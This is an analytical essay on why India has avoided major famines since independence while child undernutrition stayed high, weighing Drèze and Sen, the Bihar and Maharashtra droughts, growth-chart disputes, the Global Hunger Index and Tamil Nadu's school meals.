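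*Addressing information and credit barriers to making India open defecation free* (Seth and Pingali, 2025) reports a trial that did change sanitation across whole villages. In five villages of eastern Uttar Pradesh, campaigners held public meetings about the dangers of open defecation and offered every household a heavily subsidised toilet. The share of women who defecated in the open fell from 98 to 4 per cent, and children's weight for age rose by almost 0.7 standard deviations compared with villages that got nothing. In another five villages, which got the subsidy without the meetings, half the women still defecated in the open and children's weight for age showed no detectable improvement.

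A gain of 0.7 is very large, and with only five villages in each group, one good harvest or outbreak of disease could distort the comparison. The gain in an earlier trial in Maharashtra, which Seth and Pingali summarise, also seems too large. Toilet ownership rose by 8 percentage points and children's height by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Under Spears's explanation, ending open defecation completely would raise height by only about 0.47, so an 8-point change should have produced about 0.04.

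Larger surveys are also inconclusive. Chakrabarti, Singh and Bruckner (2020), in *Association of Poor Sanitation With Growth Measurements Among Children in India*, found that young people exposed to poor sanitation were shorter at every age up to 18. But *The Association between Anthropometric Failure and Toilet Types* found that most of the difference between children in homes with and without toilets disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics, except for height in towns. That study compared households, so it could easily miss harm from neighbours' poor sanitation. Sanitation probably affects growth when nearly everyone in a village changes their habits, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

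This uncertainty supports the sceptics' case. Toilets became a national priority in 2014, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched the Swachh Bharat Mission (Clean India Mission) and promised to end open defecation within five years. In the part of rural Jharkhand covered by *The process, outcomes and context of the sanitation change*, official records showed every household with a toilet by 2019. The paper's own survey found 88 per cent, up from 28 per cent in 2016. A determined government could build toilets within one term, yet the national rate of wasting has hardly moved since the mission began.

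### A state that can run relief works but not clinics

The economist Lant Pritchett has a different explanation of why India does some things well and others badly. In a 2009 paper he called India a "flailing state", whose senior officials are capable and design sensible policies but have little control over the nurses, teachers and police who are supposed to carry them out.

One of his examples is a scheme in Udaipur, a district of Rajasthan, where government nurses were often absent. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster studied what happened when a local charity recorded the nurses' attendance and the government promised to cut the pay of those who stayed away. Attendance improved sharply at first. Then local health officials excused more and more absences, and within a year and a half the scheme had no effect.

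Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argued in 2004 that public services are hardest to run when they involve many separate encounters and staff must use judgement in each. Relief works involve many encounters but little judgement. An official measures how much earth a group has dug and pays the fixed rate, and a supervisor can check both. Vaccination drives are similar, and India ended polio in 2011 with some of the largest ever held. A worker who visits the mother of a sickly eight-month-old has to find out what is wrong and persuade the family to act on it. Nobody else sees whether she did this well or went at all.

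This is a serious alternative to the political accounts because it explains both of India's records without relying on voters or newspapers. It also fits the sanitation trials. In Mali, facilitators visited each village every month for a year, and children there grew taller. In Madhya Pradesh, facilitators came only once, and a quarter of the villages meant to go without the campaign received it anyway.

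But some of the causes of weak administration are political. The Udaipur scheme worked until the nurses' superiors undermined it, which they could do because the villagers who found the health post locked had no way to punish them, much as the critics of unequal power would predict. Tamil Nadu and Bihar also get very different results under the same national constitution and civil service. Pritchett's argument is most convincing about speed. A minister can open relief works in a week, but a reliable health service takes many years to build, even with strong public support.

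### China, India and 3.9 million deaths a year

China's record makes it hard to argue that India did as well as a poor country could. Drèze and Sen, using very uncertain data, judge that incomes per head in the two countries were not far apart until the late 1970s. China's grain output per head was 301 kg in 1955-57 and 305 kg in 1975-77, so the average diet had probably improved little. Yet China's life expectancy rose from the low forties around 1950 to about 65 in 1978, when India's was still only 52.

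Drèze and Sen attribute most of this lead to public services. Chinese villages had clinics, cooperative health insurance and "barefoot doctors", villagers with basic medical training. The government also rationed food in both the countryside and the towns. In 1981 China had one doctor for every 1,730 people and India one for every 3,700. Such services cost less than one might expect in a poor country, because most of the expense is wages, which are low.

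China also had the largest famine on record, with estimates of excess deaths in 1958-61 ranging from 16.5 million to 29.5 million. The government's reach into the villages made the famine worse. Officials took 28 per cent of the harvest in 1959, up from about 17 per cent two years earlier, even though the harvest had shrunk, and no newspaper or opposition party could object. The same organisation that took the grain later supplied villages with clinics.

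Drèze and Sen then compared that toll with India's ordinary deaths:

1. India's death rate was 12 per thousand people a year, and China's was 7.
2. The difference is 5 per thousand.
3. India had 781 million people in 1986, so the difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year (781 million × 5 / 1,000).
4. At that rate, India matched the highest estimate of the Chinese famine's toll in about eight years (29.5 / 3.9 = 7.6).
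5. With a lower estimate of 23 million, it took about six years (23 / 3.9 = 5.9).

They wrote that India seemed to "fill its cupboard with more skeletons every eight years" than China had in the famine. This comparison is the most famous statement of how much harm a country can do without a famine, and it depends on several assumptions.

The Chinese death rate is probably an underestimate. The demographer Judith Banister adjusted the official figures for unrecorded deaths and got 8.0 per thousand for 1984. India's figures also missed some deaths, so correcting only China's may make the gap between the two countries look smaller than it was.

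A crude death rate also depends on the ages of the population. An older population has more deaths at the same level of health, and so does one with a high birth rate, because infants also face a high risk of death. Child mortality rates avoid this problem. According to United Nations estimates, 127 of every 1,000 Indian children born around 1990 died before the age of five, compared with 54 in China. With about 27 million births a year in India, about 2 million more young children died there each year than would have died at China's rate.

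Finally, the sum counts deaths from every cause, including tuberculosis, childbirth and road accidents. Drèze and Sen were writing about deprivation in general, but people often quote the result as if it measured hunger. The last row below assumes, purely for illustration, that undernutrition was decisive in a third of the extra child deaths.

| Version of the comparison | Extra Indian deaths a year | Years to match 29.5 million | Years to match 23 million |
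|---|---|---|---|
| Drèze and Sen: 12 against 7 per thousand | 3.9 million | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Banister's rate for China: 12 against 8 | 3.1 million | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Children under five only, around 1990 | 2.0 million | 15 | 12 |
| A third of those child deaths | 0.7 million | 45 | 35 |

Even the last row gives more deaths every five years than the 3 million Sen estimated for the Bengal famine. The general point still holds, but "eight years" should not be quoted as a measure of deaths from hunger.

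The Indian figure also depends on the choice of China as the norm. The famine estimates compare China with itself in ordinary years, whereas the Indian figure compares India with one of the most successful poor countries in the world. Pakistan and Bangladesh had higher death rates than India in 1986, so measured against them India had no extra deaths. China's record is evidence of what was possible at India's income, but it does not prove that an ordinary government with ordinary luck would have achieved it.

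Repeating the sum today would give the absurd result that India saves nearly 2 million lives a year. China's population has aged so much that its crude death rate is now about 7.8 per thousand, compared with about 6.5 in India, which has 1.45 billion people. China still does better on other measures. Life expectancy is about 78 there and 72 in India, and only about 6 in 1,000 Chinese children die before the age of five, compared with 28 in India. With 23 million births a year, India has about 500,000 more child deaths annually than it would at China's rate, a quarter of the excess around 1990.

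### What China lost after 1979

China's economic reforms of 1979 doubled farm output in seven years, but they also broke up the communes that had paid for rural health care. About 90 per cent of the production brigades, the subdivisions of the communes, offered cooperative health insurance in 1977, but about 34 per cent did by 1985. The number of barefoot doctors fell from 1.8 million in 1977 to 1.3 million in 1984.

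Health in China stopped improving just as incomes began to rise rapidly. Banister estimated that life expectancy fell from 65.1 years in 1978 to 64.6 in 1984, while infant mortality rose from 37 to 50 per thousand. Drèze and Sen concluded that higher incomes had not made up for the loss of public services, and that authoritarian politics had allowed the government to withdraw those services so abruptly.

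Sen went further in an interview with Gardels, in *Amartya Sen*, calling the change in health care a terrible policy and saying that China took more than twenty years to correct it. He argued that authoritarian government depends on the "luck of the draw", because citizens get good health care while their leaders believe in it but have no means of defending it when the leaders change their minds. He also praised China for getting things done with an efficiency rare in India, though he thought China might be just as corrupt.

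Between 1978 and 1984, infant mortality rose from 38 to 67 per thousand among girls but fell from 37 to 34 among boys. The loss of clinics should have harmed both, so it probably does not explain why so many more girls died. The more likely cause is the one-child policy, also introduced in 1979, which led some parents who wanted a son to neglect or kill a daughter. Drèze and Sen discuss this explanation and warn that the estimates are speculative. The decline in health care may still explain why boys' survival improved so slowly during an economic boom.

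Elections do not always protect public services either. Sri Lanka, a democracy throughout the 1970s, cut its food subsidies in 1972 and again in 1979.

### Sri Lanka, Kerala and Bangladesh

Sri Lanka had made its greatest progress before those cuts. The government introduced free or heavily subsidised rice for everyone in 1942 and expanded health services rapidly from the mid-1940s. The death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 8.6 in 1960, when the country was still very poor. Some economists later argued that Sri Lanka's social spending had achieved little, because its progress after 1960 was unexceptional. Drèze and Sen replied that these critics had measured progress from a date when most of the gains had been made.

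Part of Sri Lanka's success came from malaria control, which suits a weak administration because teams can spray houses with insecticide by following a fixed routine. Estimates of its contribution to the fall in deaths after the war range from 23 to 44 per cent. The rest of the success required schools and clinics that worked. Politicians had reason to provide them because nearly all adults had been able to vote since 1931, two decades before India's first general election under universal suffrage.

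Kerala is a closer comparison because it has the same constitution and national parties as the rest of India. It was one of the poorer states in the late 1970s, yet its people lived to 66 on average, 14 years longer than Indians as a whole. In 1982 only 1.5 per cent of its young children were severely undernourished, compared with 6.1 per cent nationally. Its ration shops served the villages as well as the towns, and its people were much more willing to demand medical treatment.

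Politics and administrative capacity are hard to separate in Kerala. Voters elected a communist government in 1957, and Drèze and Sen note that parties in office there have usually been held closely to account. But mass schooling began long before elections, and an educated public could make better use of them when they came. In 1817 the queen of Travancore, a princely state that later became part of Kerala, ordered the government to pay the full cost of educating its people. By 1981, 71 per cent of women in Kerala could read and write, against 26 per cent in India as a whole.

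Wealth alone has done less to reduce undernutrition. Haryana is one of India's richest states, but Karlsson and colleagues found that the share of its children under three who were underweight barely changed between 1993 and 2016, while wasting rose by about 0.65 percentage points a year.

Kerala's record also partly supports the sceptics. Its infant mortality is now about 5 per thousand births, similar to that of the United States, yet 23 per cent of its young children were stunted in the 2019-21 survey. In Sri Lanka, 15 per cent of young children were wasted in 2016, a rate classed as "very high". Good government in low-income places has saved children's lives, but it has been much slower to bring their growth up to the international reference. Some researchers suspect that the reference itself is part of the reason.

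Chile cut infant deaths and child undernutrition under a military dictatorship. Between 1973 and 1985, infant mortality fell from 66 to 19 per thousand births, and between 1975 and 1985 the share of undernourished children under five fell from 15.5 to 8.7 per cent. Wages were lower for most of this period than in 1970, and unemployment was often high. But the health service monitored nearly all young children and gave extra food to those who needed it. Chile had built that service during decades of electoral competition, in which parties promised voters better social provision. The dictatorship kept the nutrition programmes going and aimed them more narrowly at the most vulnerable. Chile's record suggests that democratic politics may create an effective administration long before the results appear, and that once the administration exists, it matters most.

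Bangladesh fits neither explanation neatly. It was poorer than India for most of the past forty years, its government had a reputation for corruption, and it alternated between military rule, fiercely contested elections and one-sided ones. Yet stunting there fell from about half of young children in 2004 to 24 per cent in 2022, and Jain and colleagues also report faster progress in Bangladesh than in India. Charities did some of the work the government could not. In the 1980s one of them, BRAC, sent women from house to house to teach more than 12 million families how to treat diarrhoea with a homemade solution of salt and sugar. Open defecation fell from about a third of the population in 1990 to almost none by 2015. Derek Headey and colleagues concluded that rising household wealth and parents' schooling contributed most to the decline in undernutrition between 1997 and 2011, with smaller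 contributions from sanitation, health care and lower fertility.

West Bengal shares a language, a climate and much of its diet with Bangladesh. Its left-wing government held office from 1977 to 2011 and gave real power to elected village councils. Underweight fell faster there than in any other Indian state that Karlsson and colleagues studied. But Spears reports that children in West Bengal were shorter than Bangladeshi children from equally wealthy homes. In a 2014 paper, he and two colleagues attributed the difference mainly to open defecation, together with the lower status and poorer nutrition of West Bengal's mothers. Decades of competitive elections and active local government had not solved either problem.

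## Disputes over the two records themselves

Critics have challenged two assumptions behind every explanation so far: that India stopped having famines after 1947, and that an unusually large share of its children are undernourished. Some argue that the state of Bihar had a famine in 1966-67, and others that international growth charts class millions of healthy Indian children as stunted.

### The Bihar drought of 1966-67

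The monsoon failed over much of India in 1965 and again in 1966. Bihar had about 52 million people and very little irrigation, and its grain harvest in 1966-67 was less than half of normal. Five of its seventeen districts harvested less than 30 per cent of normal. The government had almost no grain in store, so it depended on imports, mostly American wheat sold on easy terms as food aid. Arup Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, cites an estimate that these shipments took a fifth of the American wheat crop. President Lyndon Johnson approved them a month or so at a time, partly to push India into reforming its agriculture.

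In 1967 the government distributed about 2.1 million tonnes of grain in Bihar, roughly two fifths of the supply there. Supply per head was still about 30 per cent below normal.

Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that the Bihar drought caused a famine by Sen's own criteria. Sen distinguishes famine from ordinary hunger by a sudden collapse in food consumption, which usually hits some groups much harder than others. In several parts of Bihar, average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. In May 1967, farmers in the worst areas were eating 1,840 calories a day and labourers only 1,210. In the least affected areas, labourers ate almost as much cereal as farmers did, so the drought had caused most of that gap.

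India's ban on private traders moving grain between zones made food more expensive in Bihar than it needed to be. In August 1967, rice cost 288 rupees per 100 kg in Bihar but less than 90 in Punjab. Without the ban, traders would have had a strong incentive to send grain from Punjab to Bihar.

Bihar's state government declared a famine on 20 April 1967, only two months before the next monsoon. Conditions had met the official tests by late February at the latest, but a general election took place that month. The Congress party lost power in the state, and the coalition that replaced it made the declaration. Some relief had begun earlier, but the delay is still a problem for the theory that elections make governments act, because a ruling party facing voters may prefer not to admit a famine. Voters did remove the party that had delayed, though they had many other reasons to do so.

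The press did not perform as the theory predicts either. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites the political scientist Paul Brass, who found that newspapers covered the crisis as a political drama and that Bihar's papers failed to question the official account of its causes.

### How many people died?

Myhrvold-Hanssen's evidence on deaths is much weaker than his evidence on food. He reports that Bihar's registered death rate in 1967 was 34 per cent higher than in 1968. If the true rate, normally about 21 per thousand, had risen by that much, some 375,000 more people than usual would have died.

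Maharatna's thesis shows why that figure is unreliable. About three quarters of deaths in Bihar went unregistered. In 1965 officials also cut the population figure they used to calculate the death rate from 48.6 million to 17.8 million, probably to leave out areas that had sent in no returns. The published death rate jumped from 4.9 to 16.0 per thousand in one year. Similar changes probably distorted the figures for later years. Registered deaths in 1967 were only 4 per cent higher than in 1968 and 22 per cent lower than in 1966, although that may only mean that fewer offices reported.

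Maharatna therefore used infant mortality, which is registered infant deaths divided by registered births and can be calculated without a population figure. He fitted a straight line to the rates for the preceding years and compared the crisis years with it. The line for 1962-65 predicted 70.5 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 1966, and the registered rate was 74, or 5 per cent higher. The 1967 rate was only 1 per cent above its trend, but that trend seems to include 1966, when the crisis had already begun. If the 1962-65 line were extended to 1967, that year's rate would also be about 5 per cent above trend.

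The state average hides large differences between districts. In 1967 infant mortality was 31 per cent above trend in Palamau and 28 per cent above it in Gaya, both of which had lost most of their crops. It was below trend in most of northern Bihar, where harvests were better. This is reasonable evidence that the drought killed infants where relief was inadequate, but it doesn't give a total death toll, and it leaves out adults. Tim Dyson, summarising his work with Maharatna in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, says there is little evidence of major excess mortality in Bihar, but that the data are too poor to rule it out.

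Maharashtra had much better records, and there the two demographers did find extra deaths during the drought that ended in 1973. Their larger estimate takes four steps:

1. The trend for 1966-71 predicted death rates of 9.5 per thousand in 1972 and 8.8 in 1973.
2. The registered rates were 9.9 and 10.5, so the excess over the two years was 2.1 per thousand (0.4 + 1.7).
3. Officials registered about 81 per cent of deaths, so the excess has to be multiplied by 1.23.
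4. The state had 51.6 million people, which gives about 133,000 extra deaths (51.6 million × 2.1 / 1,000 × 1.23).

A simpler method gives about 70,000 excess deaths. It compares the 1973 death rate, measured by a separate sample survey, with the average for 1972 and 1974. The larger figure assumes that the death rate would have kept falling as fast as before, while the smaller one wrongly treats 1972 as a normal year.

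Most of these deaths came after the rains returned in July 1973, and deaths increased most among infants. Death rates rose most in districts with relatively good harvests. Dyson suggests that people may have migrated there from the worst-hit districts, and also thinks the pattern is consistent with well-targeted relief. Tens of thousands of people died despite Maharashtra's relief works, which Drèze and Sen treat as the model of success.

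Dyson and Maharatna also reduced the estimate for Bengal. Sen had worked from figures for West Bengal, but they found registration data for the whole undivided province. Applying Sen's method to this data, they estimated 1.8 to 1.9 million deaths instead of 3 million, or 2.1 million after allowing for the earlier downward trend in mortality. They also found that deaths were almost back to normal by 1945, whereas Sen thought they had stayed high for years. On the new figures, the Bengal famine killed about 35 people in every thousand and the Maharashtra drought at most 2.6.

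### What counts as a famine, and as a democracy

Whether India has had a famine since 1947 depends on which test one uses.

| Test | Bengal 1943 | Bihar 1966-67 | Maharashtra 1972-73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials declared a famine | No | Yes | No |
| Food consumption collapsed | Yes, for rural labourers | Yes, most of all for labourers | It fell, but more evenly |
| Extra deaths | About 2 million | Unproven | 70,000 to 133,000 |

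An official declaration is a poor test of whether a famine occurred, since it would count Bihar and leave out Bengal. Maharashtra's legislature removed the word "famine" from the state's laws in 1963. British officials also recorded famines in which there were few extra deaths. During one in the Bombay Presidency in 1905-06, crops failed on more than half the sown area, yet the death rate fell from over 40 per thousand to about 35 or less. Dyson thinks the dry weather may have reduced plague, and Maharatna gives much of the credit to early and generous relief.

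Myhrvold-Hanssen is right that Bihar meets the test of collapsing consumption, and his complaint that Sen never formally defined famine is fair. But most researchers, and most people who repeat Sen's claim, take famine to mean mass death. If a famine requires a sharp rise in deaths, then a famine in Bihar is unproven, and Maharashtra had either a small famine or a severe drought, depending on how sharp the rise must be.

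"Democracy" is similarly hard to define. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen made the best-known version of his claim, that no famine has ever happened in a "functioning democracy", and gave Zimbabwe as one example. Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objected that if Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe qualified, the category was too loose to support a strong claim. The claim also becomes true by definition if a country with a famine is never counted as a functioning democracy. Sudan is the hardest case, because it had competitive elections and a free press between 1986 and 1989, while a severe famine killed people in the south. Defenders of Sen's claim can reply that the south was at war with the government and had little voice in parliament, but they then have to narrow the claim to exclude such cases.

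Daniel proposed a weaker version, that a government has no excuse for a famine if it cares about its people and controls its territory. This leaves out elections, so a more useful version might be that an elected government is very unlikely to let large numbers of people starve if it controls the area and needs their votes. Bihar and Maharashtra both fit this version. In 2009, the political scientists Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer compared many countries and similarly concluded that famine can kill people in democracies but usually kills fewer than it does elsewhere.

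### Were elections the cause?

Maharatna finds that Indian famines became rarer and less severe from the 1870s, long before most Indians could vote. After a famine in the United Provinces in 1907-08, India went about 35 years without another major one. The absence of major famine in the first 35 years after independence is therefore weak evidence by itself that democracy prevents famine, since India had gone about as long without one under British rule.

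Railways are one alternative explanation for India's success in preventing famine. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found in 2010 that poor rains became much less likely to cause famine in an Indian district once a railway had reached it. Traders could bring in grain from places with better harvests, which kept prices down. But two of India's deadliest famines, in 1896-97 and 1899-1900, came after the main lines were open. A labourer without wages cannot buy the grain that trains bring, so railways probably worked best together with relief.

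Rising food output is a weaker explanation for the early decline in famines because, as Drèze and Sen pointed out, output per head was falling at the time. The official index (1961 = 100) fell from 146 in the mid-1890s to 99 in 1936-46. The economic historian Alan Heston doubts these figures because they imply that crop yields kept falling for decades. If yields were stable, output grew faster than population until about 1920. But even by Heston's account, output per head fell after that, when famines were rare.

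The early decline also happened without universal suffrage, which fits the narrower claim that elections made relief dependable, not that they made it possible.

Foreign aid explains much of how Bihar avoided famine, but not how India did so in later droughts. Maharashtra got little help from abroad in 1972-73, and in 1987 India used its own grain stocks. Bihar does show that an elected government without grain stocks may need foreign help to keep its people alive.

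The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda argues in *Making Famine History* that economic growth and medical technology had nearly ended the threat of major famines worldwide by the end of the twentieth century. China has had no major famine since 1961, even without elections. In the late nineteenth-century famines that Dyson studied, deaths peaked about a year after the monsoon failed, when the rains returned and brought malaria to a weakened population. India had about 75 million malaria cases a year at independence and only about 100,000 by 1965, largely because of insecticide spraying. The Bihar drought therefore came when malaria was rare. A similar collapse in food consumption fifty years earlier would probably have killed many more people, whoever was in government.

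Olivier Rubin, a political scientist, went further in 2009, arguing that famines have happened in electoral democracies and that political competition sometimes hindered relief. The delayed famine declaration in Bihar seems to illustrate the second point.

This makes India weaker evidence for Sen's claim that elections and a free press are enough to prevent famine. It does not refute the claim, because Sen did not say that nothing else could prevent famine. Malaria control, railways, grain stocks and elections were all in place by the 1970s, so a single country's record cannot separate their effects. The best evidence for the role of elections is still the behaviour of particular governments, such as Rajasthan's before the 2003 state election.

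### Are Indian children short because they are undernourished?

The economist Arvind Panagariya disputed India's record on undernutrition in *The Myth of Child Malnutrition in India* (2012). India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, had called child malnutrition a matter of national shame, and newspapers often reported that it was worse in India than in nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa. Panagariya thought this comparison was an artefact of the WHO growth standard, which assumes that well-nourished children everywhere grow to the same average height.

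Panagariya's main evidence was child mortality. In an interview reprinted in Anveshi's *Excerpt from MFC e-group discussion*, he compared India with Chad, where children were about three times as likely to die before the age of five. Yet surveys found a higher rate of stunting in India. Counterview's *Comparisons of India's child malnutrition with Sub-Saharan Africa* (2013) reports a similar comparison between Kerala and Senegal. Infant mortality was about four times as high in Senegal, but about a quarter of young children were stunted in Kerala, compared with a fifth in Senegal. Panagariya found it hard to believe that Indian children could be worse fed yet so much more likely to survive. He concluded that they are genetically shorter, though he said, in a passage quoted in Abraham's *Malnutrition, a measuring problem*, that he did not mean to play down child malnutrition.

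The nutrition researcher Stuart Gillespie replied in the Right to Food Campaign's *Myths and Realities of Child Nutrition* (2013) that countries with higher child mortality need not have worse child nutrition. Many African countries have far more malaria and HIV than India, and these diseases kill children whether or not they are stunted.

Better survival can raise the stunting rate. Suppose 791 of every 1,000 children in a country survive and 44 per cent of the survivors are stunted. Medical care then saves another 143, and because these were the frailest children, 70 per cent of them are stunted. The stunting rate rises to 48 per cent, although no child is worse fed. The survival rates before and after are close to those of Chad and India, respectively, when Panagariya was writing, so the effect could account for a few percentage points but not the whole puzzle.

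### Birth order and son preference

If genes explained why Indian children are shorter on average than African children, the gap should appear among firstborn and later children alike. Seema Jayachandran and Rohini Pande tested this in *Choice Not Genes* (2013), using household surveys from India and sub-Saharan Africa. They found that firstborn Indian children were taller than firstborn African children, but Indian children were shorter from the second child on, and the gap grew with each later child.

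Jayachandran and Pande's full study, published in 2017, covered more than 168,000 children. They attributed the shorter height of later-born Indian children to parents' preference for an eldest son, who traditionally lives with them in old age and performs their funeral rites. Parents may spend more on that son than on the children born after him. A couple whose first children are girls may also keep having children until they have a boy, and then have less to spend on each. The pattern was stronger in the parts of India and the religious groups where son preference is stronger. Jayachandran and Pande estimated that birth order accounted for more than half of the height gap between Indian and African children.

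Dean Spears, Diane Coffey and Jere Behrman later disputed this interpretation. Only large families have a fourth or fifth child, and in India such families are unusually poor compared with smaller ones. Comparing firstborn with later-born children therefore partly compares richer families with poorer ones. Spears, Coffey and Behrman found that the Indian pattern no longer held when they compared children from families of the same size. If they are right, son preference explains much less than Jayachandran and Pande thought, but their alternative explanation is poverty, so their objection does not support the genetic explanation.

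Children of Indian descent who grow up abroad provide another test. Data for India's *Do growth standards for Indian children measure up?* describes a study by Caterina Alacevich and Alessandro Tarozzi, who found that ethnic Indian children aged two to four in England were as tall as white British children. They were about 6 per cent, or roughly six centimetres, taller than children in India, even after allowing for their parents' heights. Families who emigrate may differ from those who stay in ways that parents' height does not capture, but a gap this large is hard to explain by selection alone.

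### The children of South Delhi

The WHO's researchers measured 8,440 children for its growth standard, including Indian children from 58 affluent neighbourhoods in South Delhi. In *Should a single growth standard be used to judge the nutritional status* (2024), Elaine Borghi and Sachdev debated whether these data justify one standard for every country. Borghi, who works for the WHO, argued that they do, because differences between the six national samples accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in length, while differences between individual children accounted for 70 per cent.

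Harshpal Singh Sachdev, a Delhi paediatrician, replied that 3 per cent can still matter. He notes in the companion article, Sachdev and Borghi (2024), that the Indian children aged two to four differed from the Brazilian ones by 0.31 to 0.62 standard deviations, or 1.3 to 2.6 cm for a four-year-old boy. Nutrition programmes in poor countries typically add only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations to a child's length, so a difference of this size could make a successful programme look like a failure.

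Even this difference may not be genetic. Indian women are among the shortest in the world, and a woman who was undernourished as a girl tends to have smaller babies, even if she eats well as an adult. South Delhi's children had rich parents, but many of their grandparents had grown up poor. If that is the explanation, Indian children will get taller over several generations, and a growth chart based on their present height would build past deprivation into the standard.

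Sachdev's criticism is stronger for weight. The WHO's researchers checked that the six groups were similar in length, but published no such check for weight. In another international study of healthy mothers, Indian newborns were 0.3 standard deviations shorter than the average across all sites, but one standard deviation lighter. Indian babies also tend to have more fat and less muscle than other babies of the same weight. India's figures for wasting and underweight may therefore depend more on the choice of chart than its figures for stunting do.

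### Indian growth charts

*Should India adopt a country-specific growth reference to measure undernutrition* (S. V. Subramanian, Khailkar, Karlsson and co-authors, 2023) applied a chart based on urban middle-class Indian children to 211,164 children in the 2019-21 National Family Health Survey, which lowered the measured stunting rate from 35 to 24 per cent. Borghi objects that such charts describe how Indian children grow rather than how they could grow. Many middle-class children also have short mothers, frequent infections or poor diets, so a chart based on them will make other children with the same problems look normal.

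A 2025 study in the Indian Journal of Pediatrics has the same difficulty. Medical Dialogues' *Regional Indian growth charts significantly reduce overdiagnosis of short stature and stunting* reports that it covered 1,557 apparently healthy children who had come to clinics in western India for routine vaccinations. Of these, 22.5 per cent were stunted on the WHO chart and 10.2 per cent on an Indian chart. The researchers inferred that the WHO chart overdiagnoses stunting. But stunted children often look healthy, and one in ten of these children were stunted even on the Indian chart.

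The government has sided with the critics of the WHO standard. In 2023 the health ministry asked the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) to study how healthy Indian children grow. By January 2026, according to ThePrint's *ICMR embarks on mammoth exercise*, the council had begun recruiting 3,000 pregnant women from fairly well-off families in Delhi, Pune, Bengaluru, Indore, Shillong and Purulia. Researchers will measure their children's growth and body fat up to age two. Officials told ThePrint that some experts thought the WHO standard exaggerated undernutrition in India.

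This design is much better than basing a growth chart on a household survey, because the researchers exclude mothers with chronic illness or a complicated pregnancy and follow the same children over time. If the children match the WHO curves, the case for a separate Indian height standard will be very weak. If they are shorter, it will be hard to tell how much is due to genes and how much to the childhoods of their mothers and grandmothers.

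A paediatrician may reasonably want an Indian chart to avoid sending healthy children for tests. The government could publish results on both charts to track national progress. Replacing the WHO standard altogether would cut the reported stunting rate by about a third with no change in children's heights.

### The Global Hunger Index

Two charities, Concern Worldwide and Welthungerhilfe, publish the Global Hunger Index each year. In 2023 they placed India 111th out of 125 countries and called its level of hunger "serious". In 2025 India was 102nd out of 123, in the same category.

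The index combines four figures. The publishers divide each by a fixed value, set slightly above the highest level recorded anywhere, multiply by 100 and take a weighted average. For India in 2023 the calculation was:

| Component | India (%) | Fixed value (%) | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with too few calories | 16.6 | 80 | 1/3 | 6.9 |
| Wasting under age five | 18.7 | 30 | 1/6 | 10.4 |
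| Stunting under age five | 35.5 | 70 | 1/6 | 8.5 |
| Deaths before age five | 3.1 | 35 | 1/3 | 3.0 |

The total, before rounding the parts, is 28.7. Scores from 20 to 34.9 count as serious.

The Ministry of Women and Child Development objected that three of the index's four components concern the health of young children and cannot represent the whole population. This is a sound criticism of the index's name, since two thirds of the weight comes from children under five, and wasting alone contributes more than a third of India's score. Sachdev adds that the ranking pressures politicians to hand out more food, which may do little for stunting and could worsen obesity and diabetes.

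The ministry's other objections are weaker. It said that the calorie figure came from an opinion poll of 3,000 people. The publishers replied that they use United Nations estimates based mainly on national food supplies. The ministry also wanted them to use its own Poshan Tracker, which put wasting below 7.2 per cent but is less reliable than the household survey. Using 7.2 per cent would lower India's score to 22.3, still in the "serious" range. The score would fall to 19.6, just inside the "moderate" range, only if one also accepted the 24 per cent stunting rate from the Indian chart.

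### What survives of each record

No food crisis since independence has killed anywhere near as many Indians as the Bengal famine of 1943, even by the highest estimate for Bihar. But saying there has been "no famine" leaves out at least 70,000 extra deaths in Maharashtra and an unknown number in Bihar. Elections were only one of several reasons the toll was not higher.

The evidence for widespread undernutrition also holds up, though with smaller numbers. If healthy Indian children were 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations shorter than the WHO median, an assumption generous to the critics, the stunting rate in the latest survey would fall from 29 per cent to between 19 and 23 per cent, which is still 22 to 27 million children. This estimate assumes that Indian children's heights are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the WHO scale. Changing the growth chart would not remove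 the gap between Dalit and general-caste children or explain why wasting has barely changed in eighteen years. The claim that Indian children are worse nourished than African children is much less secure, because it depends on comparing populations with different diseases, death rates and family histories.

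## What followed when food and nutrition became election issues in India

Indian politicians have made food an election issue several times since the early 1980s, and the results can be used to test the rival explanations. If Drèze and Sen are right, children should have become much better nourished once parties competed over hunger. Under the visibility theory, only things that voters can check should have improved. Critics of unequal power expect the benefits to go to groups with votes and allies, and people who stress the difficulty of the problem expect small gains in children's growth however hard governments try.

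### Tamil Nadu's noon meals

M. G. Ramachandran, a film star known as MGR, became chief minister of Tamil Nadu in 1977. In July 1982 he launched a free cooked lunch for rural children aged two to nine, and within about two years he extended it to towns and to pupils up to 15. The city of Madras had served school meals since 1925, but on a smaller scale. Critics called the scheme an expensive way to buy votes. MGR said it came from his memories of going hungry as a child. He also had a political reason, since his party had won only two of the state's 39 seats in the 1980 parliamentary election.

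The lunches were very popular, and Drèze reports that many observers consider them one of the main reasons for MGR's lasting appeal. The rival DMK party kept them when it took office in 1989 and added an egg once a fortnight. Governments of both parties then raised the number, and by 2010 pupils were getting up to five eggs a week. In 2022 a DMK government added breakfast in primary schools.

Parents came to expect the school meal. In the early 2000s Tamil Nadu served it every day of the year, and people took any lapse seriously. In Chhattisgarh and Madhya Pradesh, according to Drèze, schools often failed to serve lunch and nobody made a fuss.

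Some of the best evaluations come from states that started school lunches later. Farzana Afridi found in Madhya Pradesh that the meals cut pupils' daily calorie shortfall by almost 30 per cent, so parents were not simply feeding them less at home. In Andhra Pradesh, Abhijeet Singh, Albert Park and Stefan Dercon found that the meals made up for growth that young children had lost in a drought.

The largest benefit of free school lunches may take a generation to appear. Suman Chakrabarti, Samuel Scott and three co-authors estimated in 2021 that children were about 0.4 standard deviations taller for their age if their mothers had grown up where every primary school pupil got a free lunch. They compared women born in different years and states, so other improvements in the states that started lunches early could explain part of the gain. MGR died in 1987, long before any such gain could appear,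 so voters must have rewarded him for the lunches themselves.

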